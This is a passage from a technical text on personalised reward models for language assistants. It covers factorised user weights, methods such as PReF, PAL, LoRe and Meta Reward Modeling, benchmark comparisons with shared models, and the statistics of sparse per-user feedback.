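Everyone shares the same J base reward functions φ, but each person has their own user weights w. Suppose φ₁ scores brevity and φ₂ scores plain language. Answer A is short but technical, so it scores 1 and 0. Answer B is long but plain, so it scores 0 and 1. If Mara's weights are 1.4 and 0.4, A's reward is one point higher than B's, and she has a 73% chance of picking A. Jonas, whose weights are −1 and 0.4, has a 20% chance of picking A.

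Recommender systems, including Hu and colleagues' television recommender, have long used the same structure, called matrix factorisation. The software gives every viewer and every film a short list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to predict how much the viewer will like the film. It learns both lists from the table of viewers and films, so nobody has to decide in advance that violence or humour matters. An assistant writes each response afresh, so a neural network computes the response's list from its text.

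Counting weights shows the saving. The table assumes 4,096 features, 1,000 people and six base functions, each a weighted sum of the features.

| Model | Weights in total | Weights for each additional person |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each person | 4,096,000 | 4,096 |
| Six base functions with user weights | 30,576 | 6 |
| One shared model | 4,096 | 0 |

Reducing the weights per person from 4,096 to six lowers the threshold for a finite estimate from 8,192 comparisons to 12. By the earlier error bound, matching the precision of Mara's single weight would take about 60 comparisons instead of 41,000. Both figures assume that the base functions are already accurate and that six are enough.

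### How PReF learns the base functions

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe a method called PReF. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where an entry of 1 means that the user preferred the first response and 0 means the second. The method has to find user weights W and base scores Φ that make these choices probable:

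P = σ(WᵀΦ)

Because the formula multiplies two unknowns, W and Φ, training from a random start can reach a poor solution. PReF therefore starts with a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique for finding the few patterns that best reconstruct a table. If half the users always pick the shorter answer and the rest always pick the longer one, one pattern is enough to reconstruct their choices. Each user's number indicates their group, and each pair's number indicates which answer is shorter.

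The SVD treats each yes-or-no choice as if it were a probability, so its result is only approximate. PReF then trains the network and the user weights together to maximise the Bradley–Terry probability of all the choices, with an L2 penalty on the user weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out the SVD or the penalty, results varied much more between training runs.

The choices alone don't determine a unique set of base functions. For any invertible matrix R,

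WᵀΦ = (WᵀR⁻¹)(RΦ)

For example, the predictions stay the same if we double every base function and halve every user weight. They also stay the same if we replace the brevity and plain-language functions with their sum and their difference, as long as we change Mara's weights from 1.4 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.5. The penalty discourages extreme user weights, but many mixtures of the functions get the same penalty.

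A learned base function therefore doesn't have to match any quality that people have a word for, though some did in this case. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each main direction, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble the traits the researchers had given their simulated users.

The SVD needs several people to judge the same pair, which rarely happens in real data, so most experiments used simulated preferences. On the simulated version of PRISM, accuracy improved little beyond six base functions when each new user gave 40 answers.

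### Ten to twenty answers from a new person

For a new user, PReF freezes the base functions and fits only the user weights. The fit is the same logistic regression that produced Mara's estimate of 1.39, but with J weights and an L2 penalty. This regression has a single best solution, so the random start no longer matters.

Shenfeld and colleagues say that 10 to 20 questions are enough. Their main simulation had 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise responses. A language model playing the user preferred the personalised response to the original model's response 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to perform as well.

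They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. Volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

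This is encouraging, because the base functions came entirely from simulated users. But no volunteer saw answers adapted to someone else's weights, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people like, as seemed to happen with UPSHIFT. The benefit may also have varied between volunteers. If the researchers calculated the interval from each volunteer's win rate, those rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, while chance alone would produce about 12.

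### Which questions to ask

Once the base functions are fixed, a developer can calculate which question would be most informative. PReF keeps a running total of what the answers so far have revealed:

H = Σ p(1 − p) · ddᵀ + βI

Here d lists the differences in base scores between the two answers in a comparison, p is the predicted probability of the person's choice, and β is the penalty strength. The sum is the Fisher information from the answers so far. For a new pair with differences d, the uncertainty of the predicted reward difference is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d), and PReF looks for the pair with the largest uncertainty.

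This rule would have found the gap in Mara's confounded comparisons, where the short answer was always the informal one. With β = 0.5, the uncertainty is about 0.7 for another pair of that kind and 2.0 for a short formal answer against a long informal one. PReF would therefore choose the second pair, which separates length from tone. It can create such a pair by steering a language model towards opposite scores in the most uncertain direction. In a test on PRISM with simulated preferences, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

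The rule does not account for whether a difference matters in practice. Suppose Mara has already answered ten questions about length and none about tone, and the assistant's candidate answers vary five times as much in length as in tone. PReF would select a question about tone, because the weight on tone is the most uncertain. But another question about length would do more to improve the choice between the answers she will see.

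Schacht and colleagues allow for this by choosing a goal for the whole set of questions. An A-design minimises the total variance of the user weights, so it would also favour a question about tone. A V-design minimises the variance of the predicted rewards for a chosen set of outputs, so here it would favour a question about length.

The best plan depends on p, which isn't known before the person answers. Schacht and colleagues' basic method assumes that every option is equally likely to be chosen and plans all the questions in advance. They also describe an adaptive version that updates the estimate and the plan after each batch of answers.

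They tested the basic method on image generation, with GPT-4.1-mini choosing the image that best matched a style such as "watercolor" from sets of four. The fitted model predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for guessing, and it kept that accuracy with as few as ten rounds of six choices. Random questions did worse with fewer rounds. These tests don't show whether people would tolerate the chosen questions, which may be strange or tiring to answer.

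### People as mixtures

PReF lets user weights take any value, whereas LoRe, which Bose and colleagues published in 2025, requires each person's weights to be positive and add up to 1. Each person's reward function is therefore a weighted average of the base functions. Each base function is a weighted sum of features from an existing reward model, which makes LoRe quick to train.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also treats each person as a mixture, but of K typical users, called prototypes. In one version of PAL, each person has an ideal point, and a response scores higher the closer it is to that point. This can represent someone who prefers medium-length answers to both short and long ones, which a weight on a simple brevity score cannot do.

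For a version of PAL with a linear map, Chen and colleagues bound the excess error for a new person, ignoring constants and logarithms, by

√((D² + D·K²)/N) + √(K/m)

Here D is the number of features, N is the number of people in the training data and m is the number of answers from the new person. In the second term, the number of answers needed grows with K, not with D. But the first term depends on how well other people's data have determined the shared part, and more answers from the new person can't reduce it. With 4,096 features, D² is about 17 million, so this bound guarantees little unless there are far more than 17 million people in the training data. Real features probably require far fewer people than this worst case.

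Chen and colleagues got PAL's best result on an easy test, a version of Reddit TL;DR in which one group of users always preferred longer summaries and the other always preferred shorter ones. With ten examples from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of choices correctly, compared with about 55% for an earlier method. When Cai and colleagues tested PAL on the labellers' real choices, it predicted 65.9% correctly for new users, slightly below the 67.8% for a shared model.

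### More answers or more people?

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, examine how many people a developer needs. Their bound applies to any model that predicts choices, including one with user weights. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the model's average loss on its data and its average loss over the whole population is at most

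(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18 · g · m · (V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

In this formula, m is the number of people who gave feedback and n is the number of comparisons from each. V_within measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between people. Only V_within is divided by n, so more comparisons from the same people do not reduce the error from V_between.

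The table gives the bound for losses scaled from 0 to 1, with V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| People | Comparisons from each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Collecting 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 people instead of 100 people cuts the bound from 0.043 to 0.011. The first row matches the usual Reddit TL;DR experiments, which learn their base functions from only 20 labellers.

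For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each person gives only one. That would be a poor way to train a factorised model, because one choice is hardly enough to distinguish a person's taste from chance. The bound limits how far the measured loss can be from the true loss, but it doesn't determine how low the loss can go.

Barreto and colleagues tested their version of the factorised reward on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten examples from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. Accuracy improved when more people contributed to training, as expected from the theory.

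In another experiment, fitting the last layer to each new user did no better than a shared model when the features had been learned from pooled data that didn't record who made each choice. A developer who discards user identities during training may therefore lose information that the features need to capture.

### When a large population is not varied enough

Having many people won't help if their tastes all vary in the same way. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, tries to explain why personal reward models beat shared ones in some studies but not in others. Kang attributes the difference to whether the population meets a condition called user diversity, which requires it to vary in every direction that can change which response is best for someone.

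A simpler condition, which guarantees the general one, is that the average of wwᵀ over all users is invertible, where w is a user's list of weights. This means that the users' weights together span every dimension.

Suppose there are three users and two base functions, brevity and informality. The users' weights are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (2, 2), so they differ in how strongly they feel but all value the two qualities equally. The average of wwᵀ is

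1.75 · [1 1; 1 1]

The determinant of this matrix is zero, so it has no inverse. All the users' choices depend only on φ₁ + φ₂, so training could add any function to φ₁ and subtract it from φ₂ without changing any prediction for these users, however many there were. But a newcomer with weights (1, −1) has a reward of φ₁ − φ₂, which the data leave undetermined. Adding enough feedback from people like the newcomer would make the matrix invertible and solve the problem. This confounding resembles that in Mara's comparisons, except that two tastes always occur together in people, rather than two qualities in answers.

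Kang measures regret, the reward a person loses when the assistant returns a response that isn't the best one for them. If the diversity condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the assistant runs, even if it always acts on its current estimate and never experiments. If the condition fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

These results cover a fixed set of users whose rewards all lie in the shared dimensions, so they don't apply directly to newcomers. The second result may also describe a case that the theorem's assumptions rule out. Those assumptions include a minimum gap between each user's best and second-best responses, and a direction that no existing user cares about can't change which response is best for any of them. The practical danger is to users who arrive later, and Kang's main simulation doesn't test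 this because it uses ten fixed users who meet the condition.

Recruitment alone may not produce the necessary variety. Chen and colleagues point out that when annotators follow a strict rubric, their choices mostly reflect the rubric. Base functions learned from those choices will miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

### Learning a good starting point

Even with good base functions, the software needs starting weights for each new person. Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai and colleagues published in January 2026, learns these starting weights by simulating what will happen with new users. It is a form of meta-learning, in which training aims to make later learning faster.

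In the inner loop, the software takes one training user, starts from the common weights w₀ and takes a small step towards the weights that best fit a few of that user's comparisons:

w = w₀ − α · (gradient of the user's loss at w₀)

The outer loop tests the adjusted weights on the user's other comparisons, then changes w₀ and the base functions so that the same small step would have worked better. Cai and colleagues used 10% of each user's training comparisons for the inner loop and 90% for the outer loop.

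Suppose the model has a single weight for short answers, with a starting weight w₀ of 0.5 and a step size α of 0.1. One step on Mara's ten choices moves her weight to 0.68, which gives a 66% chance that she picks the short answer. The normal prior gave almost the same result (68%), because a short step from a shared starting point is also a form of shrinkage.

The outer loop also gives extra weight to people whom the model still predicts badly after the inner step. It multiplies each user's loss L by

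σ((L − t)/γ)

The threshold t is set so that half of the users in each batch count as hard to fit, and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 1 point above the threshold gets a weight of 0.88, and one 1 point below gets 0.12. The extra weight helps when a user is hard to fit because their tastes are unusual, but it gives more influence to noise when the reason is that their choices are inconsistent.

The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over training users and new ones.

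| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons per user | Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, same features | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer features | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

Cai and colleagues report a relative improvement of around 1.5% over the best competing method, but their method used features from a newer reward model than most of the competitors did. With the same features, the advantage over a shared model is 0.5 points on PRISM and about 1 point on TL;DR. Using more than two base functions brought no clear gain. Real judgements may have less recoverable structure than the simulated ones, or the samples may be too small to reveal it.

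Removing the inner and outer loops lowered accuracy on PRISM by 1.7 to 1.8 points, while removing the extra weight on hard-to-fit users lowered it by only 0.3 to 0.4. For the tenth of new users with the lowest accuracy, the extra weight raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. Small test sets could produce scores this low by chance, even if the model hasn't learned the opposite of these users' preferences. If everyone's true accuracy were 65% and each person had only ten test comparisons, the lowest tenth would average about 37%.

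### Training on responses that nobody has judged

To learn more from each person's comparisons, Xu and colleagues' method, PerSPL, adds responses that nobody has judged. It first trains a factorised model with LoRe's structure on the labelled comparisons, while pushing the average reward of each pair towards zero so that scores are comparable across prompts. It then estimates how likely each user would be to choose a response with a given score.

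The software applies this estimate to a large pool of unlabelled responses. On Reddit TL;DR, it labels a response as liked by that user if the estimated probability is above 80%, and as disliked if it is below 20%. It ignores the rest. It then trains a new model on the real comparisons and these pseudo-labels, and repeats the process.

On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL predicted 81.0% of new users' choices after 12 comparisons each, compared with 78.4% for LoRe and 78.1% for a shared model. On TL;DR, its lead over Meta Reward Modeling for new users was less than a point. In four settings on TL;DR and HelpSteer2 (a dataset with simulated users), the unlabelled responses added 0.5 to 1.8 points for users in the training data but only 0 to 0.6 for new users.

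Pseudo-labels contain no new information about the person, because they come from the model's own estimate. If Mara prefers short answers but her model has learned that she prefers bulleted lists, it will label many lists as liked, train on those labels and become more confident in the mistake. The step that turns scores into probabilities may not correct this, since it uses the same comparisons that trained the model. Adding unlabelled responses without the adjustment that makes scores comparable across prompts lowered accuracy for training users by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

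PerSPL is partly protected against this because the real comparisons stay in the training data throughout and each round starts with a freshly initialised model. It also copes well with random errors. When Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels on HelpSteer2, its lead over Meta Reward Modeling grew to about 5 points. But random errors tend to cancel out across many responses, while a mistake like the one about lists affects them all in the same direction.

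The pool of unlabelled responses should also resemble the responses that users have judged. In a simulated test with 20% of labels reversed, the unlabelled responses added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 when they all came from other models.

### Tastes outside the shared dimensions

A factorised model can only represent preferences that its base functions can express. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL doesn't generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes. If the prototypes have weights of 0.2 and 1.5 for short answers, every mixture of them lies between those values. Jonas's weight is −1, so the closest the model can get is 0.2. It would give him a 55% chance of picking the short answer, but he picks it only 27% of the time. LoRe has the same limitation unless one of its base functions favours long answers, whereas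 PReF can give Jonas a negative weight.

A missing dimension affects all three methods. Suppose Mara values brevity and plain language equally, with a weight of 1 for each, but the model has a base function only for brevity. If the two qualities are unrelated in the answers she sees, she picks the shorter answer 88% of the time when it is also the plainer one and 50% of the time when it is the more technical one. The model predicts the average, 69%, in both cases. If the shorter answers in her data are always the plainer ones, the fitted weight for brevity also includes her preference for plain language, and the model predicts 88% even when the shorter answer is full of jargon.

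More answers from Mara won't correct this, because the model has no weight that could represent her dislike of jargon. With a prior, by contrast, her own data would gradually outweigh the population average. A developer could add a personal correction with a strong penalty, so it has little effect until someone has given a lot of feedback, though this correction brings back some of the variance that factorisation was meant to remove.

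One warning sign is that accuracy stops improving as a person answers more questions, while still well below the limit set by how consistently they answer. Few people will answer enough questions to reveal this, but a developer can look for the same kind of error across many users. If the model often fails for these users when one answer contains more jargon, the developer has enough shared evidence to learn a new base function. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest adding new prototypes as new kinds of user arrive. A preference that only one person has would still go unnoticed.

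## Do individual reward models serve their users better than a shared one?

In the tests on real people described so far, individual reward models beat a shared model by about three points at most, and the developers of the methods ran most of those tests. In independent comparisons, Rezk and colleagues found that a shared model usually performed better, while Dong and colleagues found that individual models were hard to beat.

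### A shared model wins on PRISM

Rezk and colleagues tested six ways of building individual reward models, including PReF, PAL, LoRe, variational preference learning (VPL) and a simple baseline that gives each user their own small network. Their main test used the real PRISM conversations, with 1,232 people for training (about 22 comparisons each) and 139 newcomers (about 15 each, to cover both fitting and testing). Every reward model in this test started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with only half a billion parameters.

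| Method | Accuracy on one comparison per newcomer | Accuracy on all test comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe (better of two versions) | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| Separate network for each user | 52.8% | 49.7% |

The main results, in the first column, use only 139 comparisons to save computation, so each has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points. Every method did worse on the full test set, which suggests that those 139 comparisons were easier than most. On the full set, the shared model's lead over PReF shrank to 1.8 points. The shared model's design made a bigger difference than that lead. A second version, which averaged the reward over all tokens in a response, reached only 59.2%, below four of the individual methods.

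The separate networks did no better than guessing, as we would expect from overfitting. On Reddit TL;DR, where each newcomer had 100 comparisons, separate networks reached 76.8%, LoRe 82.6% and PAL 87.0%, compared with 73.7% for the shared model. However, Rezk and colleagues describe the tastes in their version of TL;DR as "binary stylistic preferences", which are much easier to learn than most. When Cai and colleagues used the labellers' real choices, LoRe led a shared model by only half a point.

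Rezk and colleagues also report that a data-preparation problem affected LoRe's published results on PRISM. Their own tests aren't exact replications, because they modified PReF to score single responses and trained one version of LoRe without the existing reward model it normally builds on.

### From ranking answers to writing them

A reward model can rank finished responses well and still guide the generation of new ones poorly, so Rezk and colleagues also measured policy accuracy. This is the share of test pairs in which the response the person preferred gets the higher total guided-generation score. A response's total is the sum, over its tokens, of the language model's log-probability plus λ times the reward.

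Ranking accuracy barely predicted policy accuracy. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the methods identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. At a τ of 0.08, the two measures agree on which of two methods is better only 54% of the time. The TL;DR comparison had only eight methods, so chance typically moves τ by about 0.3 and the true link could be stronger.

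On TL;DR, LoRe reached a policy accuracy of 81%, compared with 62–65% for the language models without any reward. On PRISM, VPL roughly matched the shared model's policy accuracy even though its ranking accuracy was almost 10 points lower.

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing answers, so the researchers built another dataset, Pref-LaMP, to test newly generated text. It pairs researchers' abstracts with their papers' titles. The reward model learns to score the author's title above one from a similar paper, then guides a language model as it writes a title for a new abstract. ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between the generated title and the author's own.

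| Method | ROUGE-1, 0.5-billion-parameter writer | ROUGE-1, 7-billion-parameter writer |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, the best individual reward model | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| Eight of the author's past examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 48.9 |

The shared model ranked titles correctly 85% of the time and LoRe 66%, yet titles written with either model were equally close to the authors' own. With the larger language models, retrieving relevant examples from the author's past and adding them to the prompt worked better than any reward model.

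This result may not apply to ordinary conversations. An author's earlier titles show directly how they write titles, whereas Mara's ten choices are between answers she didn't write. A reward model can also pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without learning anything about the author. And the reward model had only half a billion parameters, even when it was guiding a language model 14 times its size.

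Pref-LaMP also exposed a flaw in the common practice of testing a reward model on its own scores for text it helped generate. The shared model improved 99.9% of titles by its own scores, but their overlap with the authors' titles rose by only half a point with the largest language model generating them.

### When each person supplies thousands of comparisons

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, all using language models with 7 billion parameters. They tested a general reward model as it was, a shared model fitted to everyone's choices, and separate models for each person. The other five methods were:

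- a shared model that sees the user's ID
- Li and colleagues' network with a vector for each user
- VPL
- retrieved examples in the prompt
- group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a small extra network to predict a person's choices from a few examples

The table shows the percentage of choices that three of these methods predicted correctly with the smallest and largest training sets.

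| Dataset | Training samples | Shared model | Separate models | Network with user vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, eight simulated users | 1,000 | 68 | 74 | 74 |
| | 100,000 | 74 | 86 | 88 |
| P-SOUPS, six simulated users | 1,000 | 50 | 74 | 55 |
| | 50,000 | 49 | 80 | 86 |
| Reddit TL;DR, five real labellers | 1,000 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| | 35,000 | 64 | 62 | 68 |

Separate models did very well on the simulated users but slightly worse than the shared model on the real ones. The general reward model, without any of the labellers' choices, reached 65% on TL;DR, so only the network with user vectors clearly improved on it. Retrieved examples, which did very well in the title test, were no better than guessing on any of the three datasets. Dong and colleagues suggest that their language model, LLaMA-2-7B, couldn't pick up subtle preferences from examples.

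They also tested the methods on new PersonalLLM users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, as accurate as separate models trained on the full dataset. The shared model reached 74%. Fine-tuning it on a new user's comparisons lowered its accuracy to between 71% and 73%, and using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave at most 75%.

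Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can also cause losses of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. They used RewardBench, a public set of comparisons in which one answer is clearly better. The general reward model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate models averaged 82% and 77%, but the shared model fell further, to 70% and 58%. The order was the same after training on PersonalLLM, but the separate models lost nothing after training on TL;DR. The losses therefore seem to come from training on these simulated preferences, whether or not the model is personal. The scores measure which answers a reward model prefers, not how much less safe an assistant would become.

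### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most in the amount of data per person. A newcomer to PRISM has about 15 comparisons, while even the smallest training sets in Dong's study come to at least 125 per user.

We can estimate how many comparisons a separate model needs before it beats a shared one. A shared model that predicts the population average for everybody has a mean squared error of τ², where τ is now the spread of people's tastes again. A separate model has no such bias, but its variance is roughly d/(n · p(1 − p)), where d is the number of weights and n the number of comparisons. The two errors are equal when

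n = d / (p(1 − p) · τ²)

For the earlier population, where the weight for short answers has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, this gives 17 comparisons for a single weight. If people differ half as much, the number rises to 68. If taste depends on 100 features and people differ as much overall as in the original population, it rises to 1,700. These figures compare only the two extremes, and pooling would reduce the error further in every case.

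The type of disagreement matters too. Dong and colleagues found that at least 30% of users reject the majority's choice in 98% of P-SOUPS pairs, 27% of TL;DR pairs and 16% of PersonalLLM pairs. Personalisation helped much less on TL;DR than on PersonalLLM, even though TL;DR has more of these contested pairs. One likely reason is that some of the disagreement between TL;DR's real labellers comes from mistakes, which no model can predict, while every disagreement in PersonalLLM reflects a fixed difference in taste.

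### Newer comparisons

A third study, *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested several of the same methods on real users with a larger base model, Llama 3.1 8B. It used an existing benchmark, for which Ryan and colleagues had selected conversations from Chatbot Arena and PRISM where personal taste seemed likely to matter.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
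| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, average of 24 scorings | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The shared model again beat the older individual methods, including GPO, which had done very well with simulated newcomers. P-GenRM beat the shared model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 points on PRISM. P-GenRM is a language model that reads some of a person's past choices, describes what that person probably wants in the current situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each answer against them. The last row averages 16 of these scores with 8 based on the preferences of similar users.

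Some of this gain may come from reasoning in words before scoring, which the shared model doesn't do. But the person's own history also seems to matter. When P-GenRM used only the eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the shared model's.

A shared model can also be a starting point for individual ones. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) compared several starting points for fine-tuning a reward model on each person's data. Starting from one model trained across all users produced the most accurate personal models on both real and synthetic data, ahead of starting from models trained on clusters of similar users. Dong and colleagues' failure with newcomers suggests that this fine-tuning needs either more data or a strong penalty.

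*Personalized RewardBench* shows how much personal information can improve accuracy. The best general reward model scored 75.94%, while Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 98–99% of the time when Ma and colleagues gave it the user's actual requirements. Inferring those requirements from a person's past questions was much harder. Adding the raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate, but a separate model trained to turn the history into a list of likely requirements recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

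Methods designed for personalisation did no better than the best general models. Ma and colleagues had to adapt these methods because each user in the benchmark has only one question. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, a shared model beat all the personalised ones in every subject area, but with an 8-billion-parameter base model, GPO and VPL beat the shared model in two of the three areas.

Even the accuracy of models given no information about the user may come partly from style. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used words such as "the" and "of" was right 61–65% of the time after training on similar pairs.

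Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models with higher benchmark accuracy lead to better replies. They used six general reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for retraining a small language model, then had another model judge the replies against each user's requirements. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and reply quality was 0.26 for sampling and 0.37 for retraining. Correlations for older personalised benchmarks were lower, at 0.03 to 0.14, but with only six models, chance typically moves the correlation by about 0.45. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy led to the second-best replies in both tests.

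### Swapping one user's model for another's

Giving each user someone else's fitted parameters shows how much of a reward model's benefit is really personal, as swapping directions did for UPSHIFT.

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) ran this test on explanations of why a product or place suits a particular user. A language model given a summary of the user's past reviews wrote 64 candidates. PAL, VPL, PReF, LoRe and GPO then each picked one, using preference data from up to eight of those reviews. Swapping users changed the overlap between the chosen explanation and the user's own text by at most 0.0008, while the methods' overlap scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.27. Every candidate was already written for that user, so the reward model had little left to personalise. Reward models are in a similar position in the many assistants that now put memories of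 the user in the prompt.

Shen and colleagues ran an experiment with two simulated users, each with 500 comparisons. They trained a language model for each user on that user's estimated weights, and a third model on equal weights. Both users preferred their own model to the other two.

### What an average can hide

If a reward model gets 70% of one person's 15 test comparisons right, the 95% margin of error is

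1.96 · √(0.7 · 0.3 / 15) ≈ 0.23

The model's true accuracy for that person could be anywhere from 47% to 93%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 comparisons. But with 139 people, the margin for the average is only about 2 points, so a study can measure the average effect of personalisation quite well while revealing almost nothing about its effect on any one person.

Suppose individual models raise accuracy by 7 points for 70% of users and lower it by 10 points for the rest, compared with a shared model. Average accuracy rises by 1.9 points, which looks like a modest success. If each person is tested on 15 comparisons and the two models disagree on a third of them on average, about a third of the people whose accuracy fell will show no loss in the test, and about a quarter of those whose accuracy rose will appear to have lost.

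A developer could still detect that the effect varies between users, even without knowing which users do worse. Chance alone would give the measured changes a standard deviation of about 14.7 points, and real differences between users raise it to 16.6. Detecting that increase requires at least 139 newcomers, the number in PRISM, and preferably several hundred.

Dong and colleagues had enough test data to report results separately for each of the eight PersonalLLM users. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

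| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 83 | 82 | 82 | 78 | 86 | 73 | 58 | 35 | 72 |
| GPO | 83 | 46 | 76 | 79 | 80 | 84 | 49 | 81 | 72 |
| Separate models | 87 | 80 | 77 | 80 | 89 | 89 | 73 | 71 | 81 |
| Network with user vectors | 90 | 83 | 85 | 88 | 86 | 95 | 88 | 57 | 84 |

User 8 has unusual tastes and agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model is 35% accurate for this user, which is worse than guessing. GPO has the same average accuracy as the shared model, but it raises user 8's accuracy to 81% and lowers user 2's from 82% to 46%. The network with user vectors has the highest average accuracy but is less accurate for user 8 than a separate model. Separate models are slightly less accurate than the shared one for users 2 and 3. VPL's results (not in the table) match the shared model's for all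 eight users, as we would expect if its user codes had collapsed.

Such failures can also affect the quality of replies. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, fitted shared and separate reward models for best-of-N sampling, using people with long writing histories. They show that the expected quality of the chosen reply is approximately

average quality + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

Here ρ is the correlation between the estimated and true rewards, σ is how much the replies vary in quality, and c is a constant. If ρ is near zero for someone, generating more replies doesn't help that person.

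For product reviews, the separate models had a slightly higher average correlation than the shared one (0.43 against 0.40), but picked worse replies overall. For five of the 20 people, the separate model gave nearly every reply the same score, with a correlation below 0.1. The shared model didn't do this for anyone.

Zhang and He largely fixed the problem by having each separate model predict its own uncertainty. Training divides the squared error on each example by the predicted variance, with a penalty for predicting a high variance everywhere, so examples the model can't fit have less influence. Across five writing tasks, the share of people with a failed model fell from 15% to zero. The method doesn't address cold starts, because it needs enough data to train a model for each person. Zhang and He also measured quality by word overlap with what the person had written, so they could label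 as many replies as they wanted without asking anyone to rate them.

### Why simulated users flatter these methods

Real people sometimes choose the answer they like less, which reduces the measured benefit of personalisation even when a model has learned their tastes correctly. Suppose an individual model matches someone's true preferences 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a shared model. If that person picks the answer they prefer 80% of the time, the two models will match 68% and 62% of the recorded choices, so the measured gain is 6 points instead of 10. Simulated users never make these mistakes, so tests on them measure the full gain. They also provide cleaner training data, which makes a gain of that size easier to achieve.

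Simulated tastes are also often simpler than real ones. In PReF's data, GPT-4o-mini simulated PRISM's participants from a description of each one. Its randomness was turned off, so its choices could depend only on the description and the model's own tendencies. Real participants also have tastes that aren't in their descriptions, and they may want different things on different days.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compares real and synthetic data at each stage of personalisation. A language model first inferred lasting facts about users from their conversations. The share of these facts that human annotators rejected or doubted was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Among the facts annotators doubted, the most common problem was reading too much into a single request, such as concluding that someone who wanted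 one translation was learning French.

When the researchers then had language models personalise answers using relevant facts, people judged the result no better than a generic answer in 54.6% of cases. AI judges gave the personalised answers inflated scores, much as they did in the memory experiment. Reward models trained on the human ratings predicted them only modestly well. A developer who uses language models both to simulate users and to judge answers could therefore see scores rise steadily for answers that real people don't prefer.

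## What happens when preferences change or the system shapes its own feedback?

Most of the methods described so far give a person's oldest choice as much weight as their newest, which works only if their taste stays the same. Once Mara is studying for her exam, the ten choices she made between meetings pull the estimate too far towards short answers.

### How quickly to forget

A forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of old data. The newest comparison has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision:

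effective sample = (Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²) = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

The last expression applies to a long history. With γ = 0.9 it equals 19, so an estimate from thousands of comparisons is no more precise than one from 19 comparisons. Mara loses little precision at first, because her ten comparisons still count as about nine.

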